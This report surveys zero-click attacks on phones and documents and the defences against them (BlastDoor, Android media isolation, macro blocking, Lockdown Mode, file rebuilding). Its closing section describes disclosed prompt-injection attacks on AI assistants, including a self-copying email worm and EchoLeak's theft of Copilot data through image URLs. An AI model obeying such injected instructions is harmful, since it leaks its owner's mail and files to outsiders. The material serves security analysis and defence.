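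Researchers found both defects quickly. The team set aside a week to examine the Dolby decoder together, and one member found the flaw in less than two days, after about three weeks of preparation. Turning the flaw into a working exploit took eight person-weeks. Another researcher found the BigWave defect in less than a day, using an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to build. Writing a basic exploit took another three weeks.

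If each of those weeks is one person's time, the total is a little over four months, and much of the preparation is reusable. The total excludes the team's earlier work on other audio decoders, which had mixed results. The team also does this for a living, and a less practised group would presumably need longer. Even so, this is a small investment for a company that sells spyware to governments.

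#### What failed on the Pixel and worked on the iPhone

Android's standard code includes a filter that limits which system calls (requests to the kernel) the decoder process can make. Google Project Zero found that the Pixel 9 lacked this filter, though several other Android 16 devices it tested had it. The team estimates that the filter would have added at least a person-month to the work of developing the attack. Nobody appears to have noticed that it was missing, and the team recommends checking such protections regularly, ideally at every release.

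A second Android protection is supposed to load the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory, so that an attacker does not know where to find it. It does not work on Pixels because of a problem that developers have known about since 2016 and decided not to prioritise. If it had worked, the driver exploit would have taken roughly six weeks longer, and the team might not have attempted it.

The same Dolby decoder runs on iPhones and Macs, where the team has so far failed to exploit the flaw. Apple compiled its version with an option that adds a check on memory bounds. The faulty calculation is still in the code, but the check stops data from running past the end of its space. The comparison is unusually clean because the same defect was exploitable in one build of the decoder and blocked in another. Google Project Zero advises Dolby to consider similar protections on every platform.

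Pixel phones since the Pixel 8 also have hardware that can detect some kinds of memory corruption, but Google leaves it off unless the owner chooses Advanced Protection, a high-security mode. Google Project Zero regrets this, though the hardware would not have stopped the Dolby exploit, because the decoder manages its memory in its own way. It would have helped more against a defect like the one in the driver.

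#### How long the phones stayed exposed

Google Project Zero reported the decoder flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Pixel's developers told the team they did not receive Dolby's fix until 8 October. A week later the team published the flaw, as its disclosure policy required. On 12 November, 139 days after the report, Samsung became the first maker to fix it on an Android phone. Pixel owners waited another 54 days, until 5 January 2026, when the flaw had been public for 82 days. The driver defect, reported on 20 June, also went unfixed on Pixels until January.

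Part of the delay came from how each company rated the flaws. Dolby said in its advisory that the decoder flaw might increase risk when combined with other known Pixel vulnerabilities, and that the risk on other kinds of device was low. Google Project Zero disagrees, because the flaw lets an attacker run code on its own, and almost every modern attack then needs a second flaw to get further. Samsung rated the decoder flaw critical. Android rated it moderate because the decoder ran in a restricted process. Android at first rated the driver defect moderate too, because an attacker had to be inside a privileged process to use it.

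So Android gave the decoder flaw a low priority because the decoder was sandboxed, and gave a flaw that allowed escape from the sandbox a low priority because few programs could reach it. In 2015 Google had rated flaws in mediaserver critical because that service was so privileged. Moving decoders into less privileged processes improved security but made their flaws look less urgent, which helped leave both flaws in this attack unpatched for months. Android has since changed its rules to rate future flaws like the Dolby one as critical.

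An update for the Pixel does not reach other phones. Their owners depend on the manufacturer, and often the mobile network, for updates. Google can update some Android libraries directly through its app store, but not the Dolby decoder, because it does not ship as part of Android.

#### Which decoders a message should reach

Google Messages made every decoder on the phone available to incoming audio, although most voice messages use only a few formats. A real message is very unlikely to be in a Dolby format, because Android phones can't record in those formats, which are used mostly for films and television programmes. The same researcher had earlier found a flaw on Samsung phones in the decoder for another format, Monkey's Audio.

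Google Project Zero therefore recommends removing Dolby's decoder and other rarely used ones from automatic processing. This looks like the least disruptive of its proposals. Phones would still transcribe nearly every message automatically, and could still play a Dolby recording when the owner asked. The change would not protect against flaws in common decoders, but developers test those more, and the team notes that attackers may find it easier to look where nobody else has. As far as the team knows, Pixel's automated bug-finding did not cover the Dolby decoder, though the team doubts that such testing would have caught this flaw.

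The team asks phone makers to make a deliberate decision about each feature like transcription, and to keep reviewing how new features change the code that a stranger can reach. It does not ask them to give up such features, and it concedes that the trade-off "can sometimes benefit users". A transcript is obviously useful to somebody who is deaf or in a meeting. The team's reports do not measure this benefit, so they do not show whether decoding every message in advance is worth the risk.

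### The Pixel 10

In May 2026, Google Project Zero (2026) published a version of the attack for the next model, the Pixel 10. It used the same audio decoder to get in, and adapting the first exploit was fairly straightforward. Instead of the BigWave driver, the Pixel 10 has a new driver for video hardware, written by the same developers. Two researchers found a serious flaw in it after two hours of reading, and writing a full exploit took less than a day.

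The attack works only on phones whose latest security update is from December 2025 or earlier, because the next update blocked entry through the decoder. Android rated the new driver flaw high severity from the start and patched it in February, 71 days after it was reported on 24 November. Android had never before patched a driver bug within 90 days of this researcher reporting it.

The handling had clearly improved, but the code had improved too little, if at all. Google Project Zero had hoped that its report on BigWave would prompt the developers to check their other drivers, but five months later it found a flaw that even a cursory look would have revealed. An attacker who already had a way through the decoder now needed about a day for the second step, rather than weeks.

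### Where AI comes into it

In the Pixel attacks, a stranger sends a message that exploits a phone's AI transcription feature, but the mechanism is quite different from prompt injection. A decoder first turns the compressed recording into plain sound, and a speech model then turns the sound into text. The attack happens during decoding, so it does not depend on a model misinterpreting the message or following instructions in it, and the recording need not contain any speech.

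The phone decoded the audio early so that AI could transcribe it. Any other feature that decoded content early would have created the same exposure, as Apple's looping GIFs did in 2021 and Google Desktop's index did long before that. In 2015, Google reduced the danger from Stagefright partly by stopping its messaging apps from automatically passing media to vulnerable code. Ten years later, its messaging app was automatically passing audio to every decoder on the phone to produce transcripts.

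The Samsung case is similar, except that the attackers were real. They targeted a service that scanned pictures to support AI-powered features, and got in through an ordinary decoding bug. Two cases are too few to tell us how much AI features have added to the overall risk, but they do show that the added exposure is practical to exploit, and in Samsung's case somebody had exploited it by 2024.

The long-standing fixes for faulty parsers apply to both cases, but they don't address the words in a transcript. A stranger's voice message could also contain a prompt injection, and even a safe audio decoder would pass it into the transcript, where an assistant with access to the owner's accounts might later read it.

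### A Pegasus infection through an old flaw

Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2 September 2026) describes an attack on a member of Serbia's student protest movement, who went to Citizen Lab after receiving a warning from Apple. Citizen Lab has high confidence in the signs of infection it found on the student's iPhone, which date from December 2025 and January 2026. The attack came through iMessage and required no action from the student.

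SHARE Foundation, the Serbian group that worked on the case, reports in its statement *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* that at least 14 people were targeted, including a member of parliament. Twelve of them had received warnings from Apple, but only the student's phone has a confirmed zero-click infection. Two other phones had a different spyware program that someone must install by hand, and the only evidence so far for the remaining eleven is Apple's warning. ThePrint reports that Apple sent warnings to people in 110 countries that August, which gives some idea of how widely governments and their suppliers use such tools but doesn't show how many phones they got into.

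Citizen Lab believes Apple had blocked this exploit by iOS 18.4.1. Apple (2025) released that version on 16 April 2025, more than seven months before the earliest signs of infection. If Citizen Lab is right, the phone had gone at least that long without the relevant update. The report does not identify the flaw or the iOS version the phone was running. In CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab says more firmly that Apple's updates "have broken this particular exploit".

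In 2021 Beer and Groß called a zero-click exploit "a weapon against which there is no defense", short of not using a device. That is true until the manufacturer fixes the flaw that the exploit uses. The Serbian student could do nothing on the day the message came, but installing an update in the preceding months would probably have prevented the infection. Citizen Lab urges people at risk to keep their phones updated and to turn on Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting that tightens security. However, in an earlier case covered by SecurityWeek, Citizen Lab found that the spyware maker Paragon could compromise up-to-date iPhones, and confirmed infections on two journalists' phones.

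## How isolation, delayed rendering and file rebuilding worked in ordinary software

An update protects a phone only against flaws that somebody has already found. Isolation, delay and rebuilding can also help against flaws that only the attacker knows about, and vendors have used all three in ordinary software for years. Researchers measured what criminals did after Microsoft blocked macros, but for most of the other measures the evidence is little more than a description of the design and a list of the attacks that got through.

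### BlastDoor

Apple added BlastDoor to iMessage with iOS 14, in September 2020. Groß, who later analysed FORCEDENTRY with Beer, spent about a week reverse-engineering the new design. A zero-click attack that uses memory corruption needs a flaw that a message can reach, a way to learn where code is in the phone's memory, a way to use the flaw to control the process and, probably, a way out of the sandbox. Groß found that Apple had made all four harder to get.

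Before iOS 14, one process decompressed each incoming message, decoded its fields, checked their types and interpreted any formatting. In the new design, that process passes the message to BlastDoor almost immediately and gets back a record with the text and a few attributes. Another service downloads any attachment, and BlastDoor builds any link preview the notification needs. At least seven services take part, so Apple could give each one only the access its job requires. Only two need the network. BlastDoor can't use the network or hardware drivers, and it can't access most files. In its configuration file, Apple describes the aim as making BlastDoor "as close to compute-only as possible".

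Apple also slowed down repeated attacks. After each crash, the phone doubles its wait before restarting the service, up to about 20 minutes, so an attack that depended on repeated crashes would take hours instead of minutes. After a suspicious crash, the phone also moves its system libraries to a new place in memory, which defeats a method attackers had used to locate them.

Apple wrote BlastDoor in Swift, a programming language that prevents most memory corruption. But some of its parsing still relied on older C and Objective-C code, which lacks that protection. The filter on requests to the kernel was still in a trial mode that blocked nothing.

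Users lost nothing visible, so Apple could give BlastDoor to everyone without asking. In December 2020 Citizen Lab reported that an iMessage exploit used against journalists did not seem to work on iOS 14. But Marczak and colleagues believed that attackers were using another exploit, FORCEDENTRY, by February 2021, about five months after iOS 14 came out. FORCEDENTRY got in through GIF code Apple had left outside BlastDoor. Other zero-click attacks on iMessage followed, including the one on the Serbian student. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that the rector of the University of Belgrade was another victim of Pegasus in 2026.

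So BlastDoor did not end these infections, but it did force attackers to replace a working exploit, which must have taken them some effort or money. Nobody outside the spyware trade knows how many iPhones they got into before or after BlastDoor, so we can't tell whether it also reduced the number of people they infected.

### Android's media service

Google took up isolation after Stagefright. According to SecurityWeek, it had been patching critical flaws in mediaserver, the service that ran Stagefright, almost every month. Austin and Vander Stoep (2016), of Google's Android security team, wrote that the service had wide privileges because it did nearly every media job on the phone, so code that parsed files could also reach the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet.

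Android 7.0, released in 2016, split the service up. Android Open Source Project's *Media framework hardening* describes what now happens when someone plays a video stored on the phone:

1. The app gives the file to mediaserver, which now mainly coordinates the others.
2. A process called the extractor works out the file's format and separates the compressed picture and sound. It has the fewest privileges of all and can't open the file itself, so it has to ask mediaserver for each piece of data.
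3. A codec process turns the compressed data into pictures and sound.

Cameras and audio hardware got their own services. In the new design, an attacker who took over Stagefright would be in a process without access to the camera, microphone, photos or internet.

In the same release, Google also had its compiler insert checks for integer overflows, which accounted for most of the Stagefright flaws. In these overflows, a program adds up how much memory it needs, but the total is too big for the space set aside for the number, so the program ends up with a much smaller figure. It then reserves too little memory and writes past the end. The check stops the program when an overflow happens. Austin and Vander Stoep give an example in which the researcher who found a flaw had supplied a patch, but the patch missed a case. The check turned the remaining flaw, which would have been exploitable, into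 a harmless crash. They write that such checks prevent most of the reported flaws in the library.

That makes it hard to know how much isolation contributed to any later improvement. The checks removed flaws, while the split only limited what an attacker could do with the remaining ones.

Google and the phone makers did most of the extra work. Google's media team had to find and fix many harmless overflows so that the new checks would not crash working apps. Phone and chip makers had to rewrite code written on the assumption that everything ran in one process. Some weren't ready, so Android 7.0 left a few components, including decoders for copy-protected video, in mediaserver, which kept more permissions than it should have.

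In 2015, one flaw in the media library could be enough to let an attacker listen through the microphone, whereas the Pixel 9 attack needed a second flaw to escape the decoder's process. This is an improvement, but a phone maker may leave out part of the design, as happened with the filter missing from the Pixel 9.

### Protected View

Microsoft introduced Protected View with Office 2010. When someone opens a Word document from the internet, Word displays it read-only in a restricted process, with macros and other active features off. Someone who only wants to know the price of an office move can read it and close the file. Anyone who wants to edit the document clicks "Enable Editing", and Word reopens it with its normal rights.

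The sandbox therefore lasts only until the reader clicks that button, and a stranger can write the document so that clicking seems necessary. Software flaws have also let documents skip the sandbox. In February 2024, Microsoft fixed an Outlook flaw that let a file open for editing straight away. Protected View relies more on its users than BlastDoor does, because they have to judge whether a document is safe from little more than how it looks. Its effect on infections is hard to separate from that of the other changes Microsoft made to Office during the same years.

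### Remote images and message downloads

Deferred rendering is older and simpler. An email can link to a picture on the sender's server, and loading that picture reveals to the sender that the address works and roughly when someone opened the message. It also passes a stranger's file to an image decoder. Outlook 2003 began blocking these pictures until the reader asked for them, and other mail programs did the same.

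When mail programs blocked remote images, readers got messages full of empty boxes. Gmail stopped withholding most images in December 2013, when Google began fetching them through its own servers, which hid the reader's location from the sender. Apple's Mail Privacy Protection, introduced in 2021, downloads remote content in the background whether or not the owner opens the message. Because every image loads, the sender can't tell which messages people read. This protects privacy, but the content now loads automatically instead of waiting for the reader to ask for it. The vendors had treated remote images mainly as a privacy problem, so they had little reason to keep the delay once they had another solution.

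Phones can delay multimedia messages in much the same way, by showing a notice and a download button. This is slightly less convenient for the owner, but the decoder receives nothing until someone taps the button. Google made a similar change to its messaging apps after Stagefright.

The weakness is that people do tap, as the targets in the Samsung case may have done. Once the file is saved, the phone can process it again without another tap.

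### Microsoft's block on macros

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Companies use macros to fill in forms and produce reports, and criminals use them to install malware. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* calls Office documents with malicious macros the most popular way into victims' systems over the seven years before Microsoft's block.

Macros ran only after the reader opened the document and clicked "Enable Content", so criminals wrote documents that gave people a reason to click. In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the new default. Windows labels files from outside with the Mark of the Web. When someone opens a labelled file that contains macros, Office checks whether the file is in a trusted folder, whether a trusted publisher has signed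 the macros, whether the employer has set a policy, and whether this user enabled the same file before the change. If none of these checks determines whether the macros can run, Office blocks them. To override the block, the user has to close the document, open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock".

Two companies that monitor malicious email measured what happened next.

| What was counted | Period | Change |
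|---|---|---|
| Macro-enabled attachments (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Down about 66% |
| Campaigns using container or shortcut files (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up nearly 175% |
| Campaigns using shortcut files alone (Proofpoint) | October 2021 to June 2022 | Up 1,675% |
| Spam carrying macro documents (IBM) | Year on year, to 2023 | Down 93% |

The first three figures come from Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. A container here is a file, such as a ZIP archive or disk image, that holds other files. According to Computer Weekly, campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October 2021 to just over 21 in June 2022. The percentage for shortcut files is so large because hardly anyone had been using them.

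Microsoft's block may not explain all of the fall that Proofpoint measured, because macro campaigns had fallen by two thirds before most customers had the block. Microsoft began a preview on 12 April 2022. Wolfe (2022), in *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros*, reported on 7 July that the company was quietly withdrawing it. The main release started on 27 July, and some businesses on slower update schedules waited until January 2023. Criminals may have been preparing for the block, which Microsoft had announced in February. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro. One large criminal group could also move the totals by itself. Proofpoint links a jump in March 2022 to the group behind the Emotet malware.

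The later figures are better evidence of the block's own effect. IBM saw almost no macro spam after late March 2023, and CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) quotes Proofpoint's finding that macros had "barely made an appearance" that year. There was no comparison group, but a technique that had dominated for seven years nearly disappeared within months of the change, and both companies attribute the decline to Microsoft.

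Criminals first moved to containers because Windows did not pass the Mark of the Web on to the files inside some of them. Microsoft fixed part of that problem in November 2022, and the major groups largely gave up disk images. Use of shortcut files peaked in June and September. Some groups turned to web-page attachments and, from December, to PDFs. One group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in one month. According to Proofpoint, by 2023 criminals no longer had one reliable technique that they all used.

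This evidence shows that the block made an easy, dependable method no longer worthwhile for criminals, who had to keep finding new ones. That seems a good result for a change that removed one button. The evidence doesn't show that fewer people were infected, because Proofpoint and IBM counted what criminals sent, and they were still sending a great deal.

The macro block also made work for customers, who had to find out which of their departments depended on macros and then sign the files, move them or mark their locations as trusted. Microsoft suspended the block in July after complaints. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* described the suspension as an overreaction. It reported that the block came back with about a thousand words of new instructions, mostly on how to get round it for documents the user wanted to open.

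Microsoft made it harder for people to consent to running a macro. A single click had offered little protection, because a stranger could talk people into it. Requiring three or four steps through a properties window apparently stopped enough people to make the attack ineffective. Macros had always needed a click to run, so this change did not test automatic ingestion.

### Lockdown Mode

Apple went much further in 2022 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It blocks most types of message attachment rather than parsing them in a sandbox, as BlastDoor does. It also turns off some complex web technologies and stops the device from joining insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. Fortune (2022) quoted Citizen Lab's director, who expected Lockdown Mode to "reduce the attack surface" and raise costs for spyware companies.

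In March 2026 an Apple spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device in Lockdown Mode. Mercenary spyware means commercial products such as Pegasus. MacTech's *Apple* (2026) notes that Apple first made this claim a year after the mode's launch. MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026) collects supporting evidence from outside the company. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, had seen no evidence of a successful attack on an iPhone that had the mode on at the time. Citizen Lab had confirmed that the mode blocked at least two attacks, one by Pegasus and one by a rival product called Predator. Google's researchers had found spyware that stopped its attack if it detected Lockdown Mode.

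#### How much "no known case" is worth

MacRumors' headline is stronger than anything Apple said. Apple is not aware of a successful attack, but how much that means depends on how many people were attacked while using the mode.

Finding no infected iPhones with Lockdown Mode on would be stronger evidence that the mode works if more targets used it, but the real share of users isn't public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators had confirmed 200 infected iPhones since 2022. If one target in a hundred used the mode and it were useless, about two of those phones should have had it on. There would still be a 13% chance of finding none, so finding none would be weak evidence. If one in twenty used it, about ten should have had it on, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 25,000.

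Many people turn the mode on because they have reason to expect an attack, which makes its clean record more impressive. But people who accept a phone that does less for security probably also install updates promptly and distrust odd messages, so some of the credit should go to those habits.

Some infections also go undetected. The researcher John Scott-Railton describes publicly disclosed alerts as the tip of a "huge notification iceberg" in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert*. Some evidence disappears because worried owners erase their phones, which the digital rights group Access Now advises against, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*. An exploit that could defeat Lockdown Mode would also be valuable, so its owner would presumably use it rarely and carefully, making it the kind of attack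 investigators are least likely to catch.

The two blocked attacks are better evidence than the clean record, because somebody attacked a phone in Lockdown Mode and failed. The spyware that aborts its attack is harder to interpret. The target is spared, but the spyware's makers may have known that the attack wouldn't work, or may have feared that a failed attempt would leave traces for a vigilant owner to take to Citizen Lab.

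In November 2026 a research team called Calif posted a video that seemed to show an exploit working on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that the attack began with a PDF that the phone's user accepted over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices. By 8 November Calif had published no technical details and Apple had not responded publicly. Even if the video is genuine, it does not contradict Apple's March statement, because it shows researchers demonstrating an attack that needed the user's help. It would show that Lockdown Mode is weaker once the owner accepts a file.

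There is good evidence that Lockdown Mode stops the attacks that spyware companies ordinarily sell, but only weak evidence that nobody can get through it. Its drawbacks are serious enough that Apple recommends it only to the very few people whom such attackers might target. Espósito (2026), in *iPhone Lockdown Mode*, likewise tells readers that they are probably not among them.

### One document through a rebuilding tool

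Content disarm and reconstruction accepts that people need their attachments, and tries to give them a harmless copy. Suppose that the office worker's employer runs such a tool on incoming mail, and the removal firm's quotation arrives as a Word document with a price table, a logo, an embedded spreadsheet and a macro. Nexor's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction*, a description by a company that sells these systems, gives the steps:

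1. The tool checks that the file really is a Word document and that its structure is intact.
2. It takes the file apart. The text, table and logo go on one side, and the macro, embedded spreadsheet and metadata on the other.
3. It throws away everything active or risky, without trying to decide whether this particular macro is malicious.
4. It builds a new Word document from what is left, and the mail server delivers that one.

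Because of the third step, the rebuilding tool has to recognise only what it permits, whereas a virus scanner has to recognise an attack and so may miss a new one. *Malicious email mitigation strategies*, an Australian government guide, calls converting attachments to another format "a highly effective method" of removing malicious content or making it harmless.

Dangerzone, a free tool that the Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains for journalists and others who receive documents from strangers, is more drastic. It opens the quotation in a sandbox without network access and turns each page into a grid of coloured dots. Outside the sandbox, it makes a new PDF from the dots. The new file leaves out the macro and everything else that did not show on the page. The worker can read the price but can't edit the table, and has to run text recognition to search the pages or copy a figure.

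#### Why the tool needs a specification

To keep only what is permitted, the tool needs an exact description of a permitted file. For Dangerzone's dots this is easy. A page 1,000 dots wide and 1,400 high, with three bytes for each dot, is exactly 4,200,000 bytes long. Any sequence of that length is a valid picture, so a checker only has to count the bytes.

The parts of a Word document refer to each other, sizes stated in one place have to match data elsewhere, and the document can contain whole files in other formats. Bratus, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for DARPA, the US military's research agency, argues that developers have to list all such relationships to be sure their code checks them, and should then generate the code automatically from a formal model of the format. DARPA's *Safe Documents* programme has produced several tools for describing formats and generating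 parsers from those descriptions. Where no exact description exists, the maker of a rebuilding tool has to guess what the format allows, which breaks legitimate documents if the guess is too strict and lets unchecked content through if it is too loose.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre long recommended avoiding the problem by converting files before checking them. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from a company that sells cross domain equipment, lists the principles. The system should turn complex data into a simple format, verify the simple version, preferably in hardware, and repeat the process for anything embedded in the file. The converter has to read the stranger's file and may be compromised, but because the check comes afterwards, the attacker then controls only a machine whose output must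 still pass a simple check.

The centre replaced most of this advice for new systems in 2026. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organisations that expect targeted attacks using unknown flaws, and it warns against relying on a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline of functions that each add some confidence in the data as it moves from a less trusted place to a more trusted one.

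#### The tool as a target

A rebuilding tool has to parse every attachment that strangers send, usually before anyone has asked to see it. This exposes it to the same kind of attack as the virus scanners that Ormandy broke into. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) includes attacks on the filtering system itself among the threats to plan for. Everfox, which has an interest in playing this down, concedes that an attacker might exploit a flaw in how a checker handles an unusual PDF. Under New Zealand's rules for government networks, in GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), the remaining risk depends partly on how much assurance an agency can place in its filters.

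Rebuilding a file can itself expose a system to serious attacks. FORCEDENTRY attacked GIF code that did roughly what a rebuilding tool does with a logo. Dangerzone's developers put the risky half of the rebuilding process in a sandbox to guard against such attacks.

Rebuilding also leaves some things in place by design. The Australian Signals Directorate says complex files offer so many ways to hide data that a filter can only reduce how much leaks out, not stop it entirely. Attackers can also send files that the tool can't take apart. CyberScoop reports that one criminal group experimented with encrypted PDFs in April 2023, possibly to make them harder for defenders to identify.

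There is little evidence of how well file rebuilding works in practice. In December 2023 the company Include Security audited Dangerzone and found no high-risk flaws, which is reassuring about the security of the tool itself but doesn't measure how many attacks it stops. Otherwise the case for rebuilding rests largely on official opinion, vendors' descriptions and the logic of the design. That logic is sound for macros and malformed pictures, but the case would be more convincing with counts like Proofpoint's.

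### Removing, moving and containing exposure

Exposure here means that a stranger's content can reach vulnerable code before the owner has decided anything. Isolation, delayed rendering and file rebuilding differ a good deal in how much exposure they allow.

| Defence | What happened to the exposure | What a stranger can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| BlastDoor and Android's split | Contained | Parsers, now with few privileges |
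| Protected View | Contained until the reader enables editing | Word's parser, in a restricted process |
| Blocked images and manual downloads | Removed until the owner asks | The code that handles the message itself |
| Macro block | Removed unless the user overrides it | Word's parser, and other types of file |
| Lockdown Mode | Removed for most attachments | Text and the few permitted types |
| Rebuilding | Moved to another program | The rebuilding tool |

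Removal has the better record against skilled attackers. Even a very good exploit for an obscure picture format fails if the phone won't decode that format. Containment works only if every route passes through the sandbox and all of the sandbox's restrictions are in place, and the attackers in the iMessage and Pixel cases needed only one omission. But containment barely affects the user, while removal takes away something that at least some people wanted.

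Most vendors isolate risky content by default and offer the removal of risky features as an option for the minority of users who fear an attack. The main exception is Microsoft's default block on macros, which the company briefly reversed. Defaults protect even people who have never heard of the danger, whereas an option such as Lockdown Mode doesn't help a journalist who doesn't know it exists.

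A less disruptive kind of removal is to stop automatically processing file formats that hardly anyone sends, as Apple did with picture formats after FORCEDENTRY and as Project Zero proposed for audio formats. The owner doesn't have to decide anything, and the approach works because software can distinguish a rare format from a common one before parsing the contents.

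## Disclosed attacks on AI assistants that read mail, calendars and documents

A prompt injection may consist only of ordinary sentences, which a mail system can't refuse the way it can refuse a rare picture format with little loss. Since 2024, researchers have published a series of prompt injections that reach AI assistants through an email, an invitation or a web page. In each of the main attacks on real products, the owner had first asked the assistant for something. The researchers nevertheless call most of the published attacks zero-click, which suggests that the assistant acted before its owner did anything.

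The table groups the main demonstrations by what led the model to read the untrusted content. None of the disclosures reports a real victim.

| Trigger | Demonstration | What made the model read the content | What the assistant could reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Email worm, picture version (2024) | The email arrived | A test mailbox | None needed; the researchers built the assistant |
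| Standing instruction | Email worm, stored version (2024) | Another email arrived and the assistant answered it | A test mailbox | As above |
| Unrelated question | Email worm, revised study | The owner asked for a draft | A test mailbox | As above |
| Unrelated question | EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | The owner asked about something else | Mail, files, company sites, Teams chats | Fixed before publication |
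| Direct request | Invitations, Google Gemini (2025) | The owner asked about coming events or recent mail | Mail, calendar, files, home devices, phone apps | New safeguards before publication |
| Direct request | ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research (2025) | The owner asked for a report on their mail | Gmail and the web | Fixed before publication |
| Direct request | Claude in Chrome (2026) | The owner asked for a summary of new mail | Sites where the owner was logged in | Rated "informative"; unpatched at publication |
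| Direct request | ChatGPT Atlas (2026) | The owner asked for a small task on a web page | Sites where the owner was logged in | Acknowledged; unpatched at publication |

### The email worm

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm*) built one in the form of an email. Its instructions make the model behind an email assistant do something harmful and repeat the instructions in its output. If the assistant puts that output into another email, the worm spreads to the recipient's assistant when it reads the same instructions.

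The researchers wrote the assistant themselves, because an attack on a real mail service might have released a working worm. They ran the victims as virtual machines on their own laptops and filled the mailboxes with their own emails.

In one version, the instructions were in an attached picture. The assistant processed the picture as soon as the email arrived, without anyone asking it to, and the model's output caused the program to send the picture on to more people as spam. This was the only demonstration in the table that took effect when the hostile message itself arrived.

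In the other version, the assistant put the hostile email into a searchable store of past messages, and nothing happened until another email arrived. If the two seemed related, the assistant retrieved the hostile email as background for its reply. The reply then contained private information from the mailbox and a copy of the hostile email's instructions. The researchers call this kind of spread "passive/lazy".

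In a revised version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues dropped the picture and tested the stored email more carefully. They made mailboxes for 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal emails researchers often use as test data. Each mailbox held 100 genuine emails and the hostile one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model then wrote 3,000 messages, some as replies and others from a subject line or a short draft. When the model received 20 past emails as background, the worm leaked something private and copied itself in about one reply in five.

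That rate partly reflects the small mailboxes. Twenty emails were a fifth of the mailbox, whereas in a mailbox of 10,000 the hostile email would compete with about a hundred times as many others for the same 20 places. The harmless text around the instructions also made a large difference. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it picked up the hostile email 77% of the time with one opening and less than 20% of the time with another. Once the assistant had retrieved the email, though, the leak and the copying still worked together more than 90% of the time, even after 11 steps from one mailbox to the next.

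In the revised study, the owner asks the assistant for a draft and then sends it. The researchers counted a copy as successful only if it was exact, so a successful draft contained the hostile instructions in full, along with a list of private details. Someone who read the draft before sending it would have had a good chance of noticing, but the tests didn't include this check, and an agent that sends replies on its own would skip it too.

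The worm also sent the stolen information to whoever received the next email, not to its author, so the likely harm was embarrassment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the study shows such a worm is feasible, and that nobody has observed one on public email systems. It adds that "zero click" here means the recipient needn't open an attachment or follow a link, though the assistant must still index, retrieve and process the email automatically.

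### EchoLeak and the unrelated question

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, company sites and Teams chats and giving the relevant passages to a language model. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use this process to steal data with a single email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

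*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that starts with an email, which the employee need not open. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine company material. The model follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into its answer in a form that sends them to the attacker. Microsoft's prompt injection filter missed this attack.

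The email therefore did nothing until the employee asked Copilot something. Reddy and Gujral assume an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally, although Ravia (2025) states in the finders' account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that the attack didn't rely on "any specific victim behavior". Aim Labs had designed its test email to match questions on several workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it for various topics. An employee who used Copilot every day would probably have set off the attack before long.

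Ravia reasonably distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks in which the user had to point a chatbot at the malicious document. In EchoLeak, an employee who asks the assistant about parental leave has no reason to think of an unopened email from a stranger, and so has no chance to be suspicious of it.

The question also affected what the attacker could steal. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched for the answer. An employee who asked about salaries would therefore have brought salary documents into the same context as the hostile email. An attack that ran when the email arrived could start sooner, but it would have less to steal unless the agent searched for more on its own.

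Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its account. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral write that the changes reportedly included options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. Using them would keep strangers' emails away from the model, including genuine ones such as a quotation from a removal firm.

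Microsoft had been less concerned about a similar attack the year before. *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents*, a list from the security company Adversa AI, describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 that showed instructions in an unopened email taking control of Copilot. Microsoft compared the risk to other things an intruder can do after breaking in, and gave the flaw no CVE number. Ten months later, it gave EchoLeak a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

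#### The image that carried the data out

EchoLeak stole data through the automatic loading of remote images, which senders have long used to see who opens their mail. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen data. When the program displaying the answer tried to load the image, it sent that address to the attacker's server.

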